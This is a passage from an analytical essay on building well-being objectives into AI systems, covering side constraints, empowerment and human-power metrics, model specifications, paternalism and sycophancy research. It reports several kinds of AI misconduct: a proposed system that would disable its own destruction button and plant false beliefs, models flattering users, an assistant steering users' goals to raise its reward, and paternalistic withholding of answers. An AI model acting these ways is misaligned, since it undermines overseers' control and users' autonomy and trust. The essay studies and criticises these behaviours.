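A threshold can also apply to well-being scores. Given the three plans for the street, A = (9, 9, 9, 1), B = (6, 6, 6, 6) and C = (8, 8, 7, 3), the system could choose the one with the highest total among those that keep everyone's score at or above a floor.

| Floor | Plans that meet it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, with a sum of 28 |
| 3 | B, C | C, with a sum of 26 |
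| 4 | B | B, with a sum of 24 |
| 7 | None | None |

A floor is easier to explain to the public than a degree of inequality aversion, and it still lets the system pursue large gains once everyone reaches it. But a small change in a prediction can change which plan the system chooses. If the system predicted 2.9 for Leo under plan C instead of 3, the lower floor would exclude the plan. A single survey answer can easily be off by a point or more, so floors work better for things that are easier to check, such as income, housing or access to a doctor.

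A designer also has to decide what happens when no plan meets the floor. One natural rule is to minimise the total shortfall, found by adding up how far each person falls below the floor. With a floor of 6.5, the total shortfalls are 5.5 for A, 2 for B and 3.5 for C, so the rule chooses B. With a floor of 9, they are 8, 12 and 10, so it chooses A, which is the worst plan for Leo even though the guarantee is more demanding. This happens because nobody scores above 9 under any plan, so minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising the sum of the scores. Minimising the largest shortfall would choose B with either floor, but that rule is the same as maximin.

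### Side constraints

Economists disagree about how to account for the principle that the state should treat people in the same position alike. Manski cites Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that some economists saw it as a by-product of maximising welfare, some as a separate value to weigh against welfare, and some as a limit on the policies a government may use. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treated rights as limits of this kind, which he called side constraints.

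The difference between a penalty and a side constraint is clearest when violating one person's right would protect the same right for others. Suppose a city's security system could stop a thief from reading five people's private messages, but only by reading a sixth person's messages without permission. If the system subtracts a penalty for every violation of privacy, whoever commits it, it reads the sixth person's messages because one violation is penalized less than five. If privacy is a side constraint, reading those messages is not in the set P of permitted actions, so the system doesn't read them and the thief reads the other five people's messages.

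Critics find this paradoxical, because if violations are so bad, it is strange to forbid the action that would reduce them. Nozick answered that each person has only one life, and there is no larger social being that benefits when one person loses something for the sake of others. Using the sixth person to protect the other five ignores this. He left open whether a constraint could be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe.

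Nozick also thought that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. In his most famous example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick thought the new distribution was fair if the earlier one was fair and everyone paid freely. A function W of the final levels can't express this idea, because the same levels could have come from theft. The system would need a record of how each holding came about, and P would depend on that record.

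Absolute constraints are also hard to apply under uncertainty, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. Almost any action has some chance of injuring someone, so a rule that forbids any risk of injury would permit almost nothing. Suppose the rule instead permits any action whose risk is below 1 per cent. A hundred independent actions with a risk of 0.5 per cent each would all be permitted, but together they have a 39 per cent chance of injuring someone (1 − 0.995^100). The designer therefore needs to set a limit on accumulated risk and decide how to divide it among the system's actions.

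Constraints can also conflict with each other. Manski gives a medical example in which a treatment works better for one group than for another. Suppose it cures 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, and nobody recovers without it. Treating the same share of each group then produces unequal cure rates. If a hospital's system must equalise both treatment rates and cure rates, its only option is to treat nobody.

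### The liberal paradox

Even very small rights can conflict with giving people what they prefer. Sen proved this in 1970 and illustrated it with a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of two people can read. Prude disapproves of the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather make Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
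|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude's right then ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it, and Lewd's right ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. If the social ranking respects that shared preference, it is circular: nobody reading is better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading. Any outcome the system picks therefore violates either one man's right or their shared preference.

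Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to. Someone would then have to check that Prude kept reading, which would intrude on the privacy the system is meant to protect. Nozick proposed letting people exercise their rights first and using the social ranking only to choose among the options that remain. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse.

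For a welfare objective, it seems better to give up the unanimous preference in such cases, because that preference rests on each man's wish to control what the other reads. Ignoring that wish doesn't clearly make either man's life worse.

### Counting options

A designer who wants to reward opportunity needs a number for the size of a capability set. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that simple assumptions about freedom of choice imply ranking sets by how many options they contain. They assumed that all sets with one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more. If {tea} and {coffee} are equal, then adding water to both leaves them equal, and repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size are equal. Sen objected that three terrible options would then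 offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

AI researchers developed a similar measure called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that one thing can carry about another. For a person's action A and the later state of the world S, it is:

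empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

Here I(A; S) is the mutual information, which measures how much someone would learn about the action by seeing the resulting state. If a person can reliably bring about any of eight distinct states, their empowerment is log2(8) = 3 bits. If everything they do leads to the same state, it is 0. If they can only turn a lamp on or off, and the switch does the opposite of what they chose 10 per cent of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

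An assistant can try to raise this number without knowing what the person wants. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the assistant clears a path through a blocked hallway so the person can go wherever they like, instead of carrying them down it. The exact number is hard to compute in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimated the influence of the actions people actually take, which made the method practical in more complicated settings.

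Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. They took programs that people had written, picked a point in each, and used another language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their running product is 0.77 after three pieces and 0.23 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth, where the program could go several ways, to the programmer.

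In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent less of what they had accepted. These are good results for a coding tool, but the sample is small, and they may show only that programmers like an assistant that stops before it starts guessing. Predictability is also a rough guide to which decisions matter, since a trivial choice such as an unusual variable name can be hard to predict and a serious design mistake can be easy to predict.

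### Other people and worthless options

Empowering one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids where an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They randomly generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on its abilities. In one case it stopped on the bystander's goal. In another it left the bystander trapped in a corner, since the user had no reason to go there.

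An assistant that inferred the user's goal and served it, and that could also freeze the bystander, reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, against 27 per cent for the empowerment maximiser with the same powers. Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Designers who sum empowerment must therefore decide how much weight to give each person, as they must when summing well-being.

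Sen's complaint about counting also applies to empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either give the person control of seven switches that are unrelated to any goal or make all four goals reachable. If the person gets the switches, they can flip one or do nothing at each step, which allows 8^3 = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits. If the goals are made reachable, the person can reach any one of them at any of the three steps, or reach none, which allows 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore provides the switches, because they allow more sequences, even though they don't help the person reach any goal.

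Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so any control over outcomes could serve some goal. Even then, empowerment and a score based on how attainable the goals were ranked the situations only moderately alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. The researchers don't claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective on its own.

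### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals into the measure and combine it across people. Their system considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates the chance that the person would reach each one if they tried. With the settings they used in their experiment, a person's power is:

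X_i = sum over possible goals of (chance that i reaches the goal)^2

power_i = log2(X_i)

Squaring the chances favours reliable options. If a person can reach two goals for certain, X = 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they have a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of four goals, X = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and their power is 0 bits, although the expected number of reachable goals is two in both cases.

For a population, the score at each moment is:

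U = −(1/X_1 + 1/X_2 + ... + 1/X_n)^1.1

The part in brackets is the isoelastic rule with e = 2, applied to options instead of well-being. Suppose two people each have two certain options, so that the bracket is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one person loses an option, that person's term alone becomes 1, and no number of extra options for the other person can make up for it. The formula therefore protects a person's last real choice, much as a right would. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the system from trading people's power at one time for power at another. The system adds up U over the future and favours actions with higher totals, but it does not always choose the action with the highest total, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

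Because people in this model make mistakes, Heitzig and Potham's system sensibly limits how many options it offers and asks for confirmation before acting. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many options as possible, but this system stops at about e^β − 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms and β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 3, that is about 19 options. If the person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent, the 2025 version asks for confirmation twice. The version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) asks once, because it also counts the delay in the final, successful attempt.

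The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in a simple world, but an experiment with only one person could not test how the system shares power between people. The 2026 paper derives its formulas from explicit assumptions and adds no experiment.

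Heitzig and Potham acknowledge some less welcome incentives. Their system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would make them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, since the system would produce them only when doing so raised total human power. That defence is weak, because it relies on their measure of power being right, and a person who can no longer switch off a machine has lost an unusually important option.

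The formula gives that option no special importance. Under the 2026 paper's neutrality assumption, a person's power depends on how attainable their possible goals are, not on what those goals are. Someone who can choose among 16 wallpapers has a power of 4 bits if each wallpaper counts as a goal. Someone who can choose whether to vote and whether to see a doctor has four combinations and a power of 2 bits. The capability approach inspired this measure, but Sen was concerned with the opportunities that people have reason to value.

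Weighting the goals would fix this, if someone supplied the weights. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could gradually learn which goals a person actually has and give those more weight. The problem of adaptive preferences would then return, because the woman who left school at ten may no longer have education among her goals.

They also mention using human power as a constraint, so that a system could pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power never fell below its starting level. This constraint might be impossible to meet, since old age, for example, can reduce people's abilities regardless of what the system does. A single floor on total power would also let the system take away someone's vote and compensate them with a wider choice of wallpaper. Separate floors for particular options, as in Nussbaum's list, would rule that out.

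## Who may choose the objective

Nussbaum wrote a list of capabilities for every society to guarantee, while Sen wanted each society to write its own. Their disagreement is partly about who has the authority to choose, and the same issue arises for every part of a welfare objective. Knowing which objective is best doesn't give someone the right to impose it on people who disagree. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Voters who do have the right to choose an objective may still choose a poor one.

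### Reasonable pluralism

Rawls took up the question of authority in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different religious and moral views, because the evidence about how to live is complex, people weigh it differently, and their experiences differ. He called this reasonable pluralism and thought only oppression could end it. By "reasonable" he meant willing to live with others on terms they could also accept. A Catholic and an atheist can both be reasonable in this sense, but someone who wants the law to make everyone share his faith is not.

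Rawls concluded that political power over basic matters needs public justification, meaning that its supporters must be able to defend it with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. "It protects everyone from arbitrary arrest" is such a reason, but "scripture commands it" is not. Ideally, people reach an overlapping consensus, supporting the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because nobody should have to pretend to believe.

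Rawls was writing about states, which people can't easily leave. A customer who dislikes one AI assistant can try another, but switching wouldn't help if the leading models all had the same idea of a good life. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a small number of scientists largely determine the values of those models, and more than a billion people a month use standalone AI systems.

### Neutrality and its critics

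Many liberals hold that the state should not justify its policies by claiming that one way of life is better than another. This neutrality applies to the reasons for a policy rather than its effects, so a law that protects free speech can be neutral even though it may well cause some churches to lose members and others to gain them.

OpenAI takes a similar position on its models, whose intended behavior it describes in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the approved response provides the plan without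 demanding that the user first justify the business ethically.

Political perfectionists reply that the state may promote valuable ways of life. (They needn't accept the perfectionist theory of well-being.) They argue that neutrality is impossible because neutralists already rank freedom and equality above, say, obedience to God. People also disagree about justice as deeply as they do about the good life, so if disagreement bars the state from acting on a view of the good life, it seems to bar the state from acting on a view of justice too.

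Some perfectionists add that neutrality would be undesirable even if it were possible. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a government should help to keep good options available. It can do this without forcing anyone to take them, for example by subsidising a concert hall. Raz was much more wary of coercion, because it reduces autonomy.

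AI companies' documents support the claim that neutrality is impossible. Anthropic uses a written constitution to describe and train the values of its model, Claude. Lawfare points out that the constitution's concern with privacy, self-determination and individual well-being comes from a particular Western liberal tradition. OpenAI's tobacco example isn't neutral either, since it puts the user's freedom above the health of future smokers.

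Some objectives are more partisan than others. A company can justify "don't mislead users about medical risks" to far more people than "encourage users to marry", and a designer can prefer the objectives that need the fewest contested assumptions.

### Gabriel's three routes to fair principles

In 2020 Gabriel applied Rawls's ideas to AI alignment. He considered three ways for people with different values to agree on principles. One was to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps around human rights, but he thought it might be too early to speak of one about AI. Another was to choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know their own moral beliefs and so can't design the principles to favour their religion or politics. The last was to combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure, which faces the difficulties Arrow identified.

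Gabriel expected people behind the veil of ignorance to choose different principles for different technologies, such as personal assistants. They might also want some principles to apply to all of them. Someone who didn't know how rich they were, for example, might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that people are not bound by a contract they merely would have signed. A defender of the veil of ignorance can answer that it tests fairness and does not establish consent. But a company that relied on it would still lack its users' actual agreement.

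### Three experiments in choosing principles

Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance experimentally in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants took part in a game in which members of a group harvested trees from fields of varying density. They chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of helping the worst-off member or that of raising the group's total harvest. Only some participants knew their own position in the group when they chose.

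People behind the veil more often chose to help the worst-off and gave fairness as their reason. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. That stability is encouraging, but the veil hid only their place in the game. They kept their religions and moral beliefs, and everyone agreed on what counted as a good harvest. The experiment therefore did not test how people settle disagreements about what counts as a benefit, only how they share one they agree on.

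Raphael Koster and colleagues let a system learn a rule from votes in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round of their game, four players with unequal funds decided how much to put into a common pot. The pot grew, and a redistribution rule determined each player's share. The researchers first compared three rules over games of ten rounds. In a made-up example, one player has 10 coins and invests 5, the other three have 2 coins each and invest both, and the pot grows by 60 per cent to 17.6.

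| Rule | Shares the pot | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By amount invested | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their funds each player invested | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, players invested less as the game went on, since they got the same share whatever they put in. The researchers then trained simulated players to imitate how people had invested and voted, and used these simulations to search for a rule that would win votes. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to anyone who invested less than about half their funds. A majority of new human players preferred it after trying it and the other rules.

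This procedure has the advantage that people voted on rules they had experienced. But in a group with one rich player and three poor ones, a rule can win with only the poor players' votes, and the procedure does not protect the rich player. The researchers also chose the game and made winning votes the aim.

In the third experiment, members of the public wrote principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to be demographically representative, submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers grouped the most widely supported statements and rewrote them as principles. They then trained a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which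 a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's version, and it did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. Public drafting therefore need not make a model less capable. The tests did not show whether the public's principles were better for users' well-being.

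*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the openness of this approach, because people can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. It also warns that principles backed by most participants would govern everyone else. The project's scoring reduced this danger by sorting participants into groups with similar voting patterns and favouring statements that every group supported. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. One statement has the support of 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one, for 80 per cent overall. Another has the support of 65 per cent of each group. Multiplying the groups' rates gives 0.19 for the first statement and 0.42 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. But this scoring does not protect a minority too scattered to form its own group.

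Writing a principle also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow each principle in their constitutions. Its tests found that models did well on principles about what to avoid and struggled with principles about what to do. If that pattern persists in newer models, it is a particular problem for flourishing, since most of what people would write about a good life is about what to do.

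### What the companies did next

Both companies have since used public input but kept the final decision. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the public project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec that differed from respondents' views. OpenAI rejected some of the respondents' proposals, including custom political content and erotica, as too risky. A group of OpenAI staff must still approve changes to the Model Spec. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists Anthropic employees, several Claude models and other contributors as authors, and acknowledges outside reviewers.

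A survey gives the public influence, but the public would have authority only if the company had to accept some results it dislikes. However, a thousand people have no obvious right to decide for a billion, and a sample of Americans has even less right to decide for users in Lagos or Jakarta.

### Weak and strong paternalism

Collective procedures best suit rules that everyone must share. An objective that covers a person's own way of life raises the problem of paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good. Weak paternalism interferes with a person's means when those means would defeat the person's own ends. Strong paternalism interferes with the ends themselves, on the grounds that they are mistaken.

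Suppose a man asks an assistant for a schedule for a seven-day fast. If he wants to be fit for a race the following week, and the assistant withholds the schedule because fasting would ruin his chances, this is weak paternalism. If he is fasting for religious reasons and accepts the risk, withholding the schedule on the grounds that health matters more than devotion is strong paternalism. Refusing because he plans to impose the fast on his daughter isn't paternalism towards him, because the purpose is to protect her.

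An assistant can often avoid both kinds by asking whether he takes insulin, telling him about the dangers and then answering. Some philosophers allow temporary interference to check that a person knows what they are doing. On this view, a stranger may stop someone from stepping onto a broken bridge, but must let them decide once they know it is broken.

One defence of withholding is that nobody has a right to an assistant's help, and the man can look elsewhere. This defence works better for an open refusal than for a vague answer that leaves out the schedule, because the vague answer lets him think he has been told everything, and he then has no reason to look elsewhere.

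Weak paternalism depends on judging people's ends correctly. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests would defeat the user's own aims. An assistant that identifies 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would flag 45 requests correctly and 95 incorrectly, so about two thirds of its interventions would be mistakes. If it only gave a warning, those 95 people would lose a few seconds, but withholding the answer would deny them something they had good reason to want.

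Acting without permission is even worse. A 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a hypothetical app designed to be the user's best friend. The app detects that the user is stressed and clears all their meetings, including the ones they need to attend.

### What the model specifications require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) rules out such behaviour. An assistant must stay within the limits agreed with the user, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. It may politely push back against a harmful request but should respect the user's final decision. Without evidence to the contrary, it should assume that users have a "weak preference" for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This is a form of perfectionism because OpenAI chose those aims, but a mild one because users can override them.

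OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue revenue for the company, and it has committed not to optimise their responses for usage time that doesn't benefit users. According to Search Engine Journal, it trains ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. Users can ignore this encouragement, but someone who has decided that an AI companion suits them may still find it patronising. OpenAI gives younger users more protection. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs.

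*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives well-being a more direct role. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect their right to make their own life decisions. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy over their welfare. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

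That last test relies on idealised preferences, so the model itself has to predict what the user would think on reflection. If the prediction is wrong, the model overrules the user by following a rule meant to respect them.

Both companies combine some concern for user well-being with a strong presumption that adults may decide for themselves, and neither treats well-being as a quantity to maximise. However, these documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec requires.

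### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues want more active support for flourishing and less central control over what it means. *Positive Alignment* has sixteen authors, nine of whom list an affiliation with a leading AI company: seven with Google DeepMind, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. The others work at smaller companies or at universities, including Oxford, Stanford and Tufts. The authors write for themselves, not for their employers.

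Positive alignment means developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative and that "actively support human and ecological flourishing". Under this definition, the support must also be pluralistic, allowing for different ideas of a good life, and context-sensitive, since what helps a child may not help an adult. It must be user-authored, so that people choose the aims the system pursues with them, and polycentric, with many legitimate bodies overseeing AI systems instead of one company or government.

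The condition about users is their main answer to paternalism. They contrast guidance that users have consented to with what they call "technocratic imposition". A woman who asks an assistant to challenge her whenever she puts off writing her novel has consented to guidance. A company that decides its users should be more productive and trains the assistant to challenge them all is imposing its own aim, even if the assistant uses the same words in both cases. Someone who wants no guidance may also choose a system that just follows instructions.

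Laukkonen and colleagues think that central control might work for preventing harm but not for promoting flourishing. They argue that knowledge about what makes a life good is spread among millions of people, and that a central authority's attempt to define a good life would end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values.

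Instead, they imagine companies supplying general models and other organisations adding values to them. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might decide how strict the assistants in its forums should be. Professional bodies and local groups could write their own norms, which members could copy, change or leave. Governments would set broad outcomes and license private regulators to check them. Citizens chosen by lot could help clarify where people disagree, rather than force agreement.

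This arrangement avoids making everyone live under one theory of well-being, but it isn't neutral. Laukkonen and colleagues want shared models to rest on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. They admit that some cultures reject such values and that any attempt at alignment starts from some cultural standpoint. Their proposal looks closer to Raz's view than to strict neutrality, since it promotes the conditions people need to choose how to live and leaves much of the choice to them.

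### Can users choose freely?

A user's choice of aims is less independent than the word "authored" suggests. Most people accept default settings, which somebody else has to choose. Users can also choose only from the packages on sale, and competition may not improve these as much as Laukkonen and colleagues hope. If people prefer flattery to truth, sellers of value packages have the same reason to flatter them as sellers of any other assistant.

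The assistant may also influence the choice. Suppose a man asks for help choosing a goal for the year. He might learn Portuguese, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or take a daily walk, with a 90 per cent chance. If training rewards the assistant for each goal its users achieve, steering him towards walking triples its expected score. It can do this without lying, by mentioning walking first and with more enthusiasm. He then pursues a goal that he chose and agrees is his own.

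If he is asked again later, his answer may reflect a year of the assistant's influence. Hibbard's plan to keep relearning people's values has the same flaw. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise part of the danger. Language models already push back against requests and mildly rebuke users, which can gradually change social norms, and they fear that central control of this process would amount to cultural engineering. Dividing control among many providers makes it less likely that everyone drifts in the same direction, but it does much less for the individual, who may use one assistant for years and find it hard to leave because it knows so much about them.

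Some aims also affect people who didn't choose them. A parent chooses the homeschooling package that the child has to live with. A religious community may adopt strict settings that its dissenting members can escape only by leaving their friends. If each group chooses its own objective, the question of who may choose arises again within the group, where weaker members may have less protection than under a public rule.

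Letting users choose the objective is still better than imposing one, because a person who can see an aim and withdraw it can correct some mistakes that a company would never notice. But user choice needs safeguards. A company could stop rewarding an assistant for success at goals it helped to choose, record what users wanted before they started using it, and let them take their data elsewhere. Researchers could also randomly assign people to different assistants and compare their aims a year later. If the aims had shifted in a different direction for each assistant, the assistants would have influenced what their users chose.

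## Training a system on well-being

Even when a company writes about users' flourishing, much of its assistant's training still rewards replies that raters or users approve of. Approval is quick and easy to collect, and it is a good guide for many tasks, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can soon see whether it works. Advice about whether to leave a husband takes longer to check. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that replies which earn good ratings now may later harm people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency.

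### Approval and flattery

Approval also comes from only one of the people affected. If a man asks an assistant about a quarrel with his sister, only he rates the reply, and he will probably prefer one that takes his side.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. Across all the material in the study, which included general requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, the models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Newer models have replaced some of those tested, such as GPT-4o,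 so today's rates may differ.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

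| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply from the model, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these effects on judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, so they were unlikely to have rated it lower for flattery.

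A company that trained on these quality ratings would therefore push its model towards flattery. The experiments give weaker evidence that flattery makes lives worse. They included no neutral reply, so criticism may explain part of the difference. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some of the people who felt more certain may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions just after the conversation, but what matters to the man and his sister is whether they are still speaking months later.

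### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in well-being mode that would measure success later. They think current training settles three questions by default and that a company should answer them deliberately.

| Question | Current default | In a well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| When does the company measure success? | At the end of the reply | Days or weeks later, by clarity, regret or progress towards goals |
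| Who counts? | The current user | The user, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups get agreement or challenge |
| How does the assistant behave? | It complies unless a safety rule applies | The user picks a role, and the assistant may disagree if it gives reasons |

The three roles are a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach that challenges the user. Anderson and colleagues think a single default personality can't satisfy everyone. Users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering, and again when it seemed cold.

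The main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A comforting reply may be reasonable on any one evening. But after several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off facing the facts, and rating each reply on its own would not have revealed the problem.

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that approval is the right target for a general-purpose assistant because it produces systems that most users like. Anderson and colleagues agree that approval can remain the default target for coding and summaries. Another objection concerns paternalism. They reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and can overrule it, but they admit that labels and default settings would still steer people.

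The third objection is that measuring long-term outcomes is unreliable and invades privacy. They propose collecting a minimum of data from volunteers, and point out that companies already shape long-term outcomes by optimising for engagement without checking the results. This is fair, but it leaves a sampling problem. People who volunteer for a coach probably take criticism better than most, so a model that suits them might discourage everyone else.

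The last objection is that companies could fix the problem with better menus and instructions, without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would still tend to act against those instructions. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, but a company could test it fairly cheaply by comparing a model only instructed to coach with one trained to coach.

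### From a delayed outcome to a reward

A reward called "welfare" may have nothing to do with how people's lives go. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model with a "social welfare reward" equal to the square root of user welfare times model welfare. Half of user welfare was the quality of the answer, and the other half came from keeping the answer and the reasoning behind it short. The method raised users' satisfaction ratings by 11.3 per cent, which is useful for an assistant that solves maths problems and answers factual questions. But harm to a user who followed the answer would not lower the reward.

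To train on well-being in the sense used here, a company could go through these steps:

1. Choose a delayed outcome, such as how content people are with their relationships three months later, before seeing any results.
2. Assign consenting users at random to different versions of the assistant, and put the question to a random sample of them after three months.
3. Record early signals from the first week or two, such as whether people did what they had planned to do.
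4. Fit a model that predicts the three-month answer from the early signals.
5. Use that prediction as the reward in training.
6. Keep fixed limits on deception, manipulation and harm to other people, so that a higher predicted outcome can't compensate for them.
7. Survey new users and refit the prediction as the assistant and its users change.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) similarly proposes turning measures that track users over time, including signs that they are losing skills, into either numerical rewards or constraints that training must satisfy.

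A company needs early signals because waiting for people's later answers is slow and expensive. Suppose those answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points, the company needs about 6,300 answers from each group. If only 62 per cent of people reply, as in the second round of the Global Flourishing Study, it has to contact about 10,000 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 points, which might be more than a single conversation produces, takes a hundred times as many.

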